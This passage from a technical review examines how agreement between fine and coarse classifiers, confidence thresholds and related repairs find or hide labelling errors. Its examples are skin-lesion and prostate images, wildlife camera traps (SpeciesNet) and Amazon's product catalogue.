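| Prostate tissue | 68.4% | 69.2% | 191 | 167 |

The system reduced cross-group errors on all three datasets and added less than 2% to the processing time. The 34% reduction on skin lesions came entirely from benign lesions labeled malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. Malignant lesions labeled benign, usually the more dangerous mistake, rose from 67 to 70, so the danger to patients did not necessarily fall by 34%. The prostate results are better in this respect, because cancerous tissue labeled benign fell from 136 to 115 cases.

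The program that predicts the type of error had an easy task on the prostate images, because there is only one benign class and a wrong "benign" label must therefore be a cross-group error. A rule that labels those errors cross-group and every wrong cancer grade within-group would be right for 615 of the 670 errors, or 91.8%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report 91.9% accuracy for the program. If that figure covers all 670 errors, the program's trees learned almost nothing beyond this rule.

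Finding the errors was much harder. On the prostate images, the error detector was right 68.3% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would have been right 68.4% of the time.

For the skin lesions, they also trained a separate classifier to choose only between benign and malignant. It was right on 89.4% of the pictures. The groups implied by the original fine labels were right on 85.5%, and those implied by the corrected labels were right on 90.4%. The one-point difference between the corrected labels and the separate classifier is about 15 pictures, too few to settle which is better.

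They used this second classifier only for comparison and did not check the fine labels against it, but the published accuracies show that such a check would have found some errors. The fine classifier chose the wrong group for 220 lesions, and the separate classifier did so for about 160. Even if all 160 were among the 220, the check would have flagged the other 60 or so (at least 27% of the cross-group errors). It could have flagged many more if the two classifiers shared fewer mistakes.

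### Comparisons with confidence

None of these benchmark studies compares disagreement with the confidence baseline at an equal number of flags.

The study of targeted correction comes closest, although it compares two ways of using the same probabilities, not confidence with disagreement. Its baseline flagged every label whose confidence was below the average. The reported precision and F1 determine roughly how many labels each method flagged:

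| Images | Error detector: flags | Precision | Recall | Confidence: flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2,000 | 62% | 28% | 6,400 | 51% | 76% |
| Skin lesions | 180 | 67% | 39% | 500 | 45% | 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 130 | 49% | 10% | 760 | 48% | 54% |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude that their detector is more precise than confidence, but the two methods flagged different numbers of pictures. On the cats and dogs, the confidence baseline flagged about three times as many as the detector. Keeping only the 2,000 least confident labels would probably have raised the baseline's precision, though not necessarily above 62%, since less confident labels tend to be wrong more often. On the prostate images, the baseline was almost as precise as the detector while flagging nearly six times as many pictures, which suggests that it would have been more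 precise if both had flagged the same number.

Another approach combines confidence and disagreement. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPROUT, a system that calculates up to nine measures of uncertainty for each prediction. Two of them, the highest probability and the entropy, use only the classifier's probabilities. Others depend on whether additional classifiers, called checkers, choose the same label. The remaining measures include whether the classifier gives similar inputs the same label and how unusual the input is. A final program, trained on other datasets, uses all these measures to accept or reject the prediction.

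On one set of network traffic data, SPROUT caught every error made by a simple classifier. The classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time and SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its predictions, so almost every prediction it rejected was wrong. On pictures of food, SPROUT reduced the share of accepted wrong labels from 16.7% to 3.3% for AlexNet, an early image network. It helped much less on flowers and facial expressions.

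Khokhar and colleagues also measured how much the final program relied on each input. The numbers below are shares of a total of 100%:

| Measures | Image classifiers | Classifiers for data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other classifiers | 58.6% | 87.2% |
| Highest probability and entropy | 32.7% | 6.3% |
| All other measures | 8.6% | 6.3% |

This is the best evidence in these studies that disagreement contains information that confidence lacks, but it doesn't show how many errors each signal would find alone. When two measures contain similar information, the program may rely on one and give the other a low share, even if the other would have worked nearly as well. Khokhar and colleagues compared SPROUT with classifiers that had no monitor, not with a confidence threshold that rejected the same number of predictions.

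The checkers may also be more accurate than the classifier they check. SPROUT compared AlexNet with five newer networks. If those networks are better at recognizing food, replacing AlexNet with one of them might provide much of the benefit, which matters because SPROUT made classification four to five times slower. All the checkers also choose from the same labels as the main classifier, so they can find within-group errors that a group classifier would miss. Their results therefore can't be used to predict how well a fine and a coarse classifier would work together.

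Confidence can also help decide which disagreements to examine. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find wrong labels in datasets. The method flags a label when two models both choose something else with high confidence. Requiring higher confidence produces fewer but more reliable flags. In manual checks on ImageNet, the method did better than confident learning, the technique that found few of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP. Hao and colleagues note that it works better when the two models are more independent.

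A consistency check could use the same idea to rank its flags. A picture labeled "beagle" would rank higher if the group classifier was very confident that it showed a truck than if the group classifier was nearly undecided. The probabilities would need adjusting first, because a confidence of 0.9 may correspond to different accuracies in the two networks. Hao and colleagues fitted such an adjustment on half of the ImageNet validation pictures. On the other half, it reduced the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 26 percentage points to 3.

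An equal-number test would need very little data beyond what these studies already collected. For Kricheli and colleagues' ImageNet subset, it would compare the 25 contradictions with the 25 fine labels with the lowest confidence, and count the wrong labels in each set. It should also count the errors that appear only among the contradictions. A consistency check that found 15 errors when the low-confidence baseline found 20 could still be worth running if most of its 15 were confident mistakes that the baseline missed.

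## Experiments that remove the disagreement instead of flagging it

When a system's two labels contradict each other, it can use one classifier to correct the other instead of sending the input to a person. Developers can also train the two classifiers to disagree rarely. Both approaches can make the labels more accurate, but they also produce fewer flags, and any uncorrected errors that are no longer flagged will be harder to find.

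### Repairing the label with the group classifier

The simplest repair is Hierarchical Ensembles, the multiplication that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on species and genera. Let qᵢ be the fine classifier's probability for label i, and let r(π(i)) be the group classifier's probability for the group that contains i. The new probability is

sᵢ = qᵢ · r(π(i)) / Σⱼ qⱼ · r(π(j)),

and the label with the highest value becomes the answer. With three labels, it works like this:

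| Label | Fine probability | Group probability | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0.45 | 0.20 (truck) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Beagle | 0.40 | 0.80 (dog) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Pug | 0.15 | 0.80 (dog) | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The fine classifier alone would predict "pickup" and the group classifier "dog", so the rule would flag the picture. The multiplication changes the fine prediction to "beagle", which is consistent with "dog".

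Jain and colleagues prove that if the group classifier's top group is right, the true label's probability never falls. In this example, the products add up to 0.53, which is the average of the two group probabilities, weighted by the fine classifier's total for each group (0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.80). Each breed's new probability is its original probability times 0.80, divided by 0.53, which is an increase of about 51%. No label in the top group can lose probability, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

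The proof doesn't guarantee that the repair produces the true label. If the picture shows a pug, the repair raises the probability of "pug" from 0.15 to 0.23, but "beagle" still has a higher probability. If the picture shows a pickup, the group classifier was wrong and the repair has replaced a correct label.

The multiplication can never turn "beagle" into "pug", because both breeds get the same multiplier and the ratio between them stays at 8 to 3 whatever the group classifier outputs. Evidence that a picture shows a dog supports all breeds equally, so it can't help to choose among them. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (Erdelez, Mettes and Bozorgtabar, 2026) found the same limit in a newer method, which adds group scores to class scores in models that match images to text. The method helped most when the model had to place new classes in a fixed hierarchy,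 and confusions between classes of the same group were among the cases where it helped least.

Even a perfect group label can therefore correct only some errors, and the share varies widely between datasets. In Wen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, knowing the true group raised accuracy by about 4 points. Liu and Zhuang (2026) ran a similar test in *H2EDL* on skin images with 40 possible diagnoses. When they restricted each prediction to diagnoses within the correct top-level category, accuracy rose from about 57% to 79%, which removed roughly half of the errors.

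With a real group classifier, the gains are smaller. Jain and colleagues' repair lowered the error rate by 1.1 points on the species data. On tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 specific labels in 201 groups, the error rate fell from 30.64% to 29.81%. In both cases, the repair reduced the number of errors by about 3%, counting the new errors it introduced. Across nine network designs tested on the species data, the improvement ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

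The remaining errors were also slightly less serious. Jain and colleagues measured the seriousness of an error by how far up the tree the first category containing both the wrong label and the right one is. On the species data, this height fell from an average of 2.39 levels to 2.15.

The repair is much more useful when specific labels are scarce. In another experiment, every training picture had a genus label, but only ten pictures per species had a species label. A plain species classifier was right 24.8% of the time, and multiplying by the genus probabilities raised this to 33.3%. With 100 labelled pictures per species, the gain was only 3 points. Many organisations have few species labels because they can afford to pay people to label birds and butterflies, but not experts to identify the species.

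The repair leaves some contradictions in place. It changes "pickup" to "beagle" only if the group classifier's odds for dog over truck exceed the fine classifier's odds for pickup over beagle. If the fine classifier gives "pickup" 0.98 and "beagle" 0.015, the group classifier's odds for dog over truck must be more than 65 to 1. Confident mistakes, which the confidence baseline also misses, are therefore the hardest to repair. An operator can still flag them afterwards by comparing the repaired label with the group label.

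### Overriding the group classifier

The rule in *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* works in the opposite direction, keeping the fine label and replacing the group label when both of its 0.5 thresholds are met.

Suppose the fine classifier gives "pickup" a score of 0.70, and the group classifier gives "dog" 0.60 and "truck" 0.40. The system changes the group label from "dog" to "truck" so that the two labels agree. If the picture shows a pickup, both labels are now right. If it shows a beagle, the change replaces the correct group label, so both labels are now wrong and no disagreement remains to flag the error. The rule can't correct a fine label, since it changes only the group label.

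The better direction depends on which classifier is weaker. On Joy's request about an electricity bill, Jev was certain of the correct intent but gave its domain no probability. The override would have corrected the domain, while multiplication would have reduced the correct intent's score to zero. But when Jev was confident in a wrong intent and the domain label disagreed with it, the override would also change the domain to match the wrong intent.

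The rule does not depend on the group classifier's confidence. It replaces "dog" with "truck" whether the probability of dog is 0.55 or 0.99. A more cautious version would override the group label only in the first case and send the second to a reviewer, because neither classifier's confidence is enough to tell which one is wrong.

### Training both levels to agree

Developers can also try to prevent contradictions during training. Park and colleagues started from the observation that the two levels often rely on different parts of a picture, as in their example of a bicycle and a feather boa. They measured this on a network designed by Chang and colleagues, using heat maps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a label. For each picture, they compared the map for the fine label with the map for the group label:

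| Labels | Overlap of the maps | Correlation where they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Only the fine label right | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Only the group label right | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The maps matched best when both labels were right. However, the table sorts pictures by whether each label was correct, not by whether the two labels contradict each other. A right fine label always contradicts a wrong group label, but a wrong fine label can still fit a right group label, as when a beagle is mistaken for a pug. The scores also varied widely between pictures, and they don't show that using different regions caused the errors, since a hard picture could produce both scattered maps and wrong labels.

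Park and colleagues then built a network, H-CAST, that has to use related image regions to predict the fine and group labels. It divides the image into small patches of similar colour and merges them in stages into larger segments. The network predicts the fine label from an early stage, where a bird's beak and wings may still be separate, and the group label from a later stage, where the same pieces form a whole bird. An additional training loss joins the scores for both levels into one distribution. The target for a beagle puts half the probability on "beagle" and half on "dog", so the network has to raise both scores together.

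H-CAST extends CAST, and the experiments compared it with a baseline that used a separate CAST network for each level. On Living-17, H-CAST raised fine accuracy from 82.9% to 85.2% and group accuracy from 88.1% to 90.8%, and it reduced contradictions from 8.8% of images to 3.2%. On Non-Living-26, a similar set of objects, fine accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.2% and contradictions fell from 11.8% to 5.3%. Both parts of the design seem to matter, since on aircraft pictures H-CAST got all three levels right for 83.7% of images, compared with 82.7% without the additional loss and 82.5% with that loss alone.

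Gao and colleagues add a loss that compares the fine and coarse predictions in both directions. In one direction, they add up the fine probabilities within each group. In the other, they give every fine label the probability of its group and rescale the results to add up to 1. With dog at 0.80 and truck at 0.20, this produces 0.44 for beagle, 0.44 for pug and 0.11 for pickup. The two breeds get equal values because the group classifier doesn't distinguish between them. The rescaling also raises the total for dog from 0.80 to 0.89, because the example has two breeds of dog and one kind of truck. Gao and colleagues tested the method on three image sets and report that the consistency loss contributed to its performance.

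They also say that when the network chooses a wrong label, it should be one from the same group as the true label. For many users this would be an improvement, since mistaking one warbler for another usually does less harm than mistaking it for a gull. But it turns cross-group errors into within-group errors, which a consistency check can find only when the group classifier is also wrong.

### Answering with a set of labels

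A system can also show uncertainty by returning several labels. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Developers take labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on, look up the probability it gave to each true label, and find a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new input contains every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. The 90% is an average over all inputs, and it holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples.

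With a hierarchy, developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each level, but the resulting sets may conflict. In the three-label example above, suppose the cut-off is 0.30 for fine labels and 0.40 for groups. The fine set is then pickup and beagle, while the group set contains only dog, so "pickup" appears without its group. Developers can instead build only the fine set and list its members' groups, here truck and dog. These nested sets can't conflict, but the group set is often larger.

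*Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (Pérez-Jove, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in network security, where the task was to identify a device's operating system from its traffic. The hierarchy has 12 families (such as Windows and Android), 50 major versions and 88 detailed labels.

| Target | Inputs with conflicting sets (separate cut-offs) | Families per set, separate | Families per set, nested | True family included, nested |
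|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 39.5% | 1.11 | 1.38 | 99.2% |
| 95% | 30.4% | 0.99 | 1.20 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 23.7% | 0.92 | 1.06 | 96.3% |
| 80% | 33.6% | 0.81 | 1.02 | 93.7% |

With separate cut-offs, the sets contained the true family almost exactly as often as the target required. The average set size can fall below one family because some sets are empty. Nested sets never conflicted, and they contained the true family more often than the target required because they listed more families.

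In this experiment, most conflicts between the sets would have been poor evidence of error. At the 98% target, the sets at each of the three levels left out the true label for about 2% of inputs, so at most about 6% of inputs were missing it at one or more levels. But the sets conflicted for 39.5% of inputs. In at least five in six of these conflicts, every set contained the true label, and the sets differed only in their other candidates.

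Pérez-Jove and colleagues recommend separate cut-offs when analysts investigate incidents, and nested sets when software automatically admits devices to a network. Nested sets also keep some of the warning that is lost when a label is repaired, because a reviewer who sees both truck and dog in a set can tell that the system hasn't narrowed the input to one group.

### Whether forced agreement hides errors

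When any of these methods makes two classifiers agree, their agreement may no longer be good evidence that they are right. Testing this requires counting the errors among inputs on which the labels agree, and few of these studies report this count directly.

Fortunately, the number follows from figures that Park and colleagues published. With two levels, an image has two right labels, two contradictory labels, or two labels that agree although the fine one is wrong. Subtracting the first two shares from 100% leaves the unflagged errors. The same figures give the precision and recall of the flags. The results for Living-17 include two pairs of separately trained networks, one using ViT, a standard image model, and the other using CAST, each with and without Jain and colleagues' repair:

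| System | Wrong fine labels | Images flagged | Precision | Recall | Unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ViT networks | 27.9% | 17.1% | 66% | 40% | 16.7% |
| The same, repaired | 28.7% | 9.9% | 62% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Separate CAST networks | 17.1% | 8.8% | 54% | 28% | 12.4% |
| The same, repaired | 16.8% | 5.2% | 68% | 21% | 13.2% |
| H-CAST | 14.8% | 3.2% | 96% | 21% | 11.7% |

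The objection is largely correct for repairs. With ViT, the repair removed flags from 7.2% of all images, but the share with two right labels rose by only 1.4 points. The other 5.9% of all images became unflagged errors, and fine accuracy fell slightly. The repair worked better with CAST, where about three quarters of the images that lost their flags ended up with two right labels, probably because the CAST group classifier was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for ViT.

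Unflagged errors increased after the repair in all seven usable comparisons across four image sets. An eighth comparison is unusable because its published figures duplicate another row's. The system can easily avoid this increase by running the check before the repair, storing the flag, and showing the reviewer both the original and repaired labels.

Consistency training did better. Compared with separate CAST networks, H-CAST reduced the flags on Living-17 by almost two thirds without increasing unflagged errors. Most of the flags it removed were false, meaning that the fine label was right and the group label wrong. These false flags fell from 4.1% of images to 0.1%. On Non-Living-26, precision rose from 58% to 91%, and unflagged errors stayed at 12.1%. A team that reviewed every flag would have done less than half the work and been left with about as many wrong labels, or slightly fewer.

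Recall fell from 28% to 21% on Living-17 and from 36% to 28% on Non-Living-26. A team with time to review more images would need another way to choose them, such as the confidence baseline.

There are also signs that stronger pressure to agree can hide errors. Park and colleagues tested five versions of H-CAST on Living-17, each trained with different losses. The full version had the most contradictions, 3.2%, and the fewest unflagged errors, 11.7%. The other four had contradictions on 1.7% to 2.6% of images and unflagged errors on 13.2% to 14.7%. For the version trained only with the loss that joins the two levels, the flags caught about 9% of wrong fine labels, compared with 21% for the full version, although the two versions had fine accuracies within a point of each other. The difference in unflagged errors between these two versions is only about 44 of the 1,700 test images, so some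 of it could be chance.

Liu and Zhuang's network keeps probabilities consistent across levels by making a separate decision at each branch of the tree and multiplying the probabilities along the path. A group's probability therefore always equals the sum of the probabilities below it. When the network mislabeled aircraft pictures, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy.

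The method made errors less serious, but it left most of the serious ones without a flag. About 45% of the fine labels were wrong, and 54% of those named the wrong manufacturer, so roughly 24% of all images had a cross-group error. The top labels at the three levels conflicted on about 7% of images, so a check could have flagged at most three in ten of these errors. Liu and Zhuang neither expected nor claim an improvement in ranking labels by confidence, so the confidence baseline probably wouldn't make up for the missing flags.

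The paper with the override rule doesn't count errors among consistent labels, but its results suggest a similar problem. On CIFAR-100, it reports consistency of 0.974 to 0.979 and fine accuracy of about 86%. If consistency is the share of images whose fine and coarse labels agree, a check could flag at most 2.6% of images, while about 14% have a wrong fine label, so its recall would be at most about 19%.

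An operator who wants both the accuracy of consistency training and a useful check could label images with H-CAST or a similar network and check the labels with a separately trained group classifier. Park and colleagues didn't test this combination. The two models could still share errors from the same photographs or wrong training labels, but no training loss would have pushed the second model to agree with the first.

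## Deployed systems: wildlife cameras and product catalogues

SpeciesNet, Google's software for identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, runs a coarse and a fine model on each image and uses fixed rules to resolve disagreements between them. Camera traps take pictures when something warm moves in front of them. A large project can collect millions of images, many of which show no animal. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet has run since 2019 in Wildlife Insights, an online platform with about 200 million images with human-verified labels. Google released SpeciesNet as open source in 2025.

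The coarse model, MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but doesn't identify species. The fine model is a classifier trained on more than 65 million images. Its 2,498 labels include species, broader categories such as the cat family, and "blank", "human" and "vehicle". A consistency check between the two models would therefore use only four groups: animal, person, vehicle and nothing.

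### The decision rules

The project's documentation, Google's *SpeciesNet*, describes how the software arrives at one label per image. It goes through these rules in order:

1. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person or a vehicle, that is the label, whatever the classifier's output. If the detector is less confident, the classifier must also have a person or vehicle among its top five labels with a reasonable score.
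2. If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector has very low confidence in an animal, the label is "blank". A score above 0.99 for "blank" is enough on its own, whatever the detector found.
3. If the top label is an animal that the software's tables exclude from the camera's country, the software replaces it with a broader category that the tables allow there.
4. If the classifier's score for a species is good enough, the species is the label. If not, the software moves up to the genus, family, order or a higher category until the score suffices.
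5. If no category has a good score but the detector is reasonably confident about an animal, the label is "animal".
6. Otherwise the label is "unknown".

Google designed the rules mainly to reduce the time people spend reviewing images, reasoning that missing an animal can be worse than misidentifying one.

The location rule is also a consistency check. It compares the classifier's label with the country the camera is in, which is known independently of the photograph. A blurred photograph can therefore mislead both models without making the location wrong. If the classifier labels a deer in England "kangaroo", the label is consistent with MegaDetector's "animal" but not with the location. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) warns that the rule can remove correct labels for escaped or introduced animals, which are outside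 their usual range, and advises switching it off in those cases.

The fourth rule, which Google calls rollup, uses only the classifier's own scores. The documentation doesn't give the thresholds, but a companion script from MegaDetector moves up the tree until the combined score passes 0.65, unless the user has turned on the location rule. Sharma and Zhao ran SpeciesNet on 13 images from Queensland, taken from records of feral cats and feral pigs. Eight kept the label "wild boar", with scores from 0.66 to 0.99. The other five did not keep the classifier's top label:

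| Classifier's top label | Score | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Wild boar | 0.62 | Pig family |
| Wild boar | 0.40 | Even-toed ungulates |
| Domestic dog | 0.44 | Mammal |
| Large-antlered muntjac | 0.21 | Even-toed ungulates |
| Blank | 0.72 | Unknown |

Rollup replaced the wrong label "dog" with "mammal", which was right because the records contained only cats and pigs. It also replaced "muntjac", a deer from Southeast Asia, with "even-toed ungulates", which is right if the picture shows a pig. Sharma and Zhao didn't enter a country, so the location rule had no effect.

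### One image on which the models conflict

The "blank" image shows how much the final label depends on the detector. The first rule didn't apply, since the final label was neither a person nor a vehicle. The second rule didn't apply either, so the score of 0.72 was too low or the detector had some confidence in an animal. The location rule applies only to animals. Rollup failed because all animals together had at most 0.28 of the classifier's score, which was too little. The detector can't have been reasonably confident about an animal, because the fifth rule would then have produced "animal".

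If the detector had drawn a box around an animal in the same picture with a confidence of 0.85, the two models' outputs would contradict each other, and the final label would be "animal". A reviewer would still have to name the species, but the image would stay in the collection of animal pictures.

If the classifier had been more certain, scoring "blank" at 0.995, the second rule would have made the final label "blank" despite the detector's box. A biologist who discards blank images would then never see the picture. A consistency check would flag this confident conflict between a coarse and a fine model, but SpeciesNet resolves it without an alert.

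The output file stores the detector's boxes and the classifier's five best labels before the location rule, and records which part of the system produced the final label. Anyone worried about missing a rare animal can use it to list images that have a final label of "blank" but also a confident animal box, without running either model again.

By default, the software gives up some independence between the two models for better labels, as the shared networks described earlier do. It gives the classifier only the part of the image inside the detector's most confident box. If that box contains a bush and the pig is standing next to it, the crop leaves out the pig. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which cropping improved F1, averaged over classes, by around 25%. Google also offers a version of the classifier that works on the full image, independently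 of the detector.

### Published accuracy

Birch and Morris report that, on images from camera-trap projects held out of training, SpeciesNet found 99.4% of those containing animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. If the last two figures apply to the same images, 1,000 animal pictures would produce about 784 correct species names, 46 wrong ones and 170 broader labels.

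Comparing the classifier with MegaDetector would expose almost none of the 46 wrong names, because all of them are names of animals and the pictures do contain animals. Reviewing the 170 broader labels wouldn't find them either. The location rule can catch a wrong name only if the named species doesn't live in the country. MegaDetector is useful for separating animals from people, vehicles and empty frames, but four groups are far too few for checking species.

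Accuracy can be much lower elsewhere. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested SpeciesNet on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, with the location rule switched on. SpeciesNet named the right species in 53.0% of the images, compared with 90.1% for a regional model. But it named a species in only 57% of them, and gave most of the rest a broader label. If none of the broader labels counted as correct, about 93% of the species names were right, almost the same as in Google's test. Rollup seems to have kept the species names reliable on unfamiliar images by giving fewer of them, so people have to identify the animals in many more pictures.

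In Fergus's other test, on 20,212 British images, SpeciesNet scored below 60% on a strict measure that also counted empty frames, while his own model scored 88.8%. Fergus works on the regional models he compared with SpeciesNet, so an independent test would help. Still, the drop in coverage is large.

Accuracy also varies between cameras, which an average doesn't show. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 camera traps and gave it a list of the species to expect at each. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at another 162. SpeciesNet is a different model, but a project that relies on its published accuracy would be wise to check a few hundred of its own images first. Projects can do this in Wildlife Insights, where predictions stay in an "Identify" tab until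 a user verifies them (*Chapter 3 Wildlife Insights*).

### Recovering species from broad labels

Someone still has to review the images that SpeciesNet labels "animal" or "mammal". In *Hierarchical Re-Classification*, Markoff and Galaktionovs (2025) tried to automate this for Animal Detect, the commercial platform they run. They used 4,018 images from a lion conservation project, in which MegaDetector had drawn 15,031 boxes. SpeciesNet labelled 2,862 of the boxes "animal", 288 "mammal" and 891 "blank", together 27% of the total.

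When the classifier labels a box drawn by the detector "blank", the two models conflict, unless the detector had very low confidence. Up to 6% of all boxes here could therefore be conflicts of this kind.

Their system has five stages:

1. It accepts every SpeciesNet label with a score of at least 0.8.
2. It labels a box "bird" if at least three of the classifier's top five labels are bird species and their scores add up to at least 0.3.
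3. It describes each box with a list of 768 numbers from CLIP and averages these lists for every label with at least five accepted boxes. The average is the centre of that label's cluster. The system then accepts further boxes whose nearest centre matches SpeciesNet's predicted species, if they are close enough to it.
4. It trains a small network that moves boxes with the same label closer together and boxes with different labels further apart.
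5. It compares each remaining box with the clusters and gives it a new label if it is close enough to one whose label fits the original broad category.

For the last stage, let D be the distance from a box to the centre of a cluster, d the average distance within that cluster, and d_max the largest such average among all clusters. The formula in the paper simplifies to

score = D / [d · (2 − d/d_max)],

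and the system accepts a new label if the score is below 0.85. For the most spread-out cluster, d equals d_max, so a new box must lie within 0.85 times the average distance. For a very compact cluster, the factor in parentheses approaches 2 and the limit rises to about 1.7 times the average distance. The system is thus strictest, relative to a cluster's own spread, where the cluster is loosest.

The second stage recovered 761 birds, and Markoff and Galaktionovs report that 96.8% of these labels were right. After that, the system relabelled another 456 boxes:

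| SpeciesNet's label | Relabelled | Given a species | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 341 | 221 | 97.9% |
| Mammal | 81 | 53 | 97.5% |
| Blank | 34 | 22 | 79.4% |
| Total | 456 | 296 | 96.5% |

The new labels were mostly right, but the 456 boxes are only 11% of the 4,041 with broad or blank labels. Even when birds are included, the system relabelled only 30%. According to the paper, 84 boxes failed every threshold and stayed "animal", which does not explain why most of the 2,824 remaining boxes were not relabelled.

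The conflicts were the hardest cases. Of the 34 relabelled "blank" boxes, 27 received a correct label, so the detector was right about at least those. Several others were too unclear for Markoff and Galaktionovs to identify with confidence. These 34 were the easiest boxes for the system to relabel, so they don't show how often the detector is right when the classifier's label is "blank".

CLIP gives the system a second description of each box, but the cluster names still come from SpeciesNet. If SpeciesNet confidently labels springbok as impala, the "impala" cluster will consist of springbok, and the system will give more springbok the wrong name. The requirement that new labels fit the old ones can't prevent this, because an old label of "mammal" excludes birds and reptiles but not impala, and "animal" excludes no species at all.

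The accuracy of 96.5% is also less surprising because Markoff and Galaktionovs chose the threshold of 0.85 to keep precision above 95%. They don't say whether they chose it on images other than those used to measure accuracy. They checked the new labels themselves, on one dataset from one kind of habitat.

Markoff has since used the method in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) to prepare images from LILA BC, the public archive that also holds the lion project's images. Many images with a species label were empty, mainly because cameras shoot in bursts and every image in a burst gets the same label, even if the animal has left. Tests of the "blank" rule therefore need labels for individual images, because a correct "blank" would count as an error if the whole burst had a species label.

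### Amazon's product catalogue

Online shops classify products to meet legal requirements, such as rules on which ones they may send by air or sell to children. *Proactive and Automatic Detection of Product Misclassifications at Massive Scale* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Amazon built to find mistakes in these labels. A large retailer may have billions of products and many thousands of classification tasks, so people can't check every label, even quickly.

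Five inexpensive models first look for labels that might be wrong:

- The first compares products in the same family, such as one shirt in several colours, which should normally have the same labels.
- The second compares similar products, using features such as numerical summaries of their names and images. Many of these features are too slow for the original classifiers, which have to work in real time.
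- The third treats yes-or-no tasks as if they were customers and their labels as if they were ratings, then looks for labels that differ from what a recommender system would predict.
- The fourth compares tasks with similar written descriptions. If two tasks ask nearly the same question, a product should get matching answers.
- The fifth uses correlations between tasks to improve the labels on tasks with little training data, and this also produces candidates.

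A model that needs more compute then checks all the candidates. It uses additional product information and is trained on human-labelled mistakes from all the tasks, because a single task usually has few or none.

Checking fine labels against coarse ones resembles comparing two tasks, "What type of product is this?" and "Which department does it belong to?", using a table that lists which answers match. The family check instead compares the answers to one question about two products, so it could find an error within a group. For example, if the blue version of a shirt has the label "shirt" and the red version has "blouse", the labels differ even though both belong to the clothing group.

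The family check can also miss shared errors. If a classifier wrongly labels every colour of a battery pack as safe to fly, the labels agree and the check finds nothing. The check can raise false alarms too, when two products in a family should have different labels. For example, a large bottle of a chemical may fall under shipping rules that don't apply to a small one. This is presumably one reason why Amazon sends conflicts to another model before changing anything.

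Unlike the confidence baseline, these comparisons don't need the classifier to produce a probability. This is an advantage at Amazon, where some classifiers are handwritten keyword rules that don't normally produce one. An operator can still compare the rules' labels with those of related products.

### The 95% rule

For each task, people check a sample of the suspected mistakes the system has found. If the share that really are mistakes meets a threshold (the paper's example is 95%), the system automatically corrects all the suspected mistakes on that task. If not, the new human labels are used to retrain the expensive model, and the process repeats until the task passes.

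Applying the rule to each task separately is sensible, because a high average could hide a task on which most corrections are wrong. At exactly 95%, the system would change 5 right labels for every 95 wrong ones. Changing a wrong label on a yes-or-no task always makes it right, but on a task with many possible labels the system also has to choose the correct replacement, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain how it does so.

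The rule can also pass weak tasks by chance. If only 90% of the detected mistakes on a task are real and people check 60 of them, the sample will still reach 95% about one time in seven. A task that fails is checked again after retraining, so with thousands of tasks, some will probably pass that shouldn't. A larger sample would reduce this risk, but the paper doesn't give the sample size.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on a subset of Amazon's product data, where it cost less than 10% as much as the original classification. They estimate that people would have needed many thousands of years to find the mistakes the system corrected, and 14.6 years to review and correct them.

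The two-page paper doesn't give the number of corrections. If a review takes one minute and a working year has 2,000 hours, 14.6 years would correspond to about 1.75 million corrections, but halving the review time would double this estimate. The paper also doesn't report the size of the subset, the precision achieved, the number of tasks that passed, the number of mistakes each of the five models found, or whether the overhead includes the cost of human labelling.

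The claim about thousands of years rests on a weak comparison, since no company would search a catalogue by having people read every label. The 14.6-year figure is more informative because it covers only mistakes the system had already found. But a simpler method that found the same mistakes would have saved the same amount of time.

### Missing comparisons

Animal Detect and Amazon both had people check labels that their systems proposed to change. This is a reasonable way to measure precision, and it can show that a system is accurate enough to use. It can't measure recall, because nobody counted the mistakes among the labels left unchanged. It also can't show that comparing labels was necessary, since a simple confidence threshold might have found many of the same easy corrections.

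The missing comparison for Animal Detect would take little work. Markoff and Galaktionovs could rank the boxes with broad or blank labels by SpeciesNet's original score for its top species, then check that species for the 296 highest-scoring boxes. Their system gave a species to 296 boxes and made 16 errors in all, so at least 280 of those species were correct. If the simple ranking did about as well, the clusters and the additional network would have contributed little.

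Amazon could run the same kind of test, checking equal numbers of conflicting and low-confidence labels, but only for tasks whose classifiers produce probabilities. For the keyword rules, checking a random sample of labels would at least show how many mistakes the comparisons miss.

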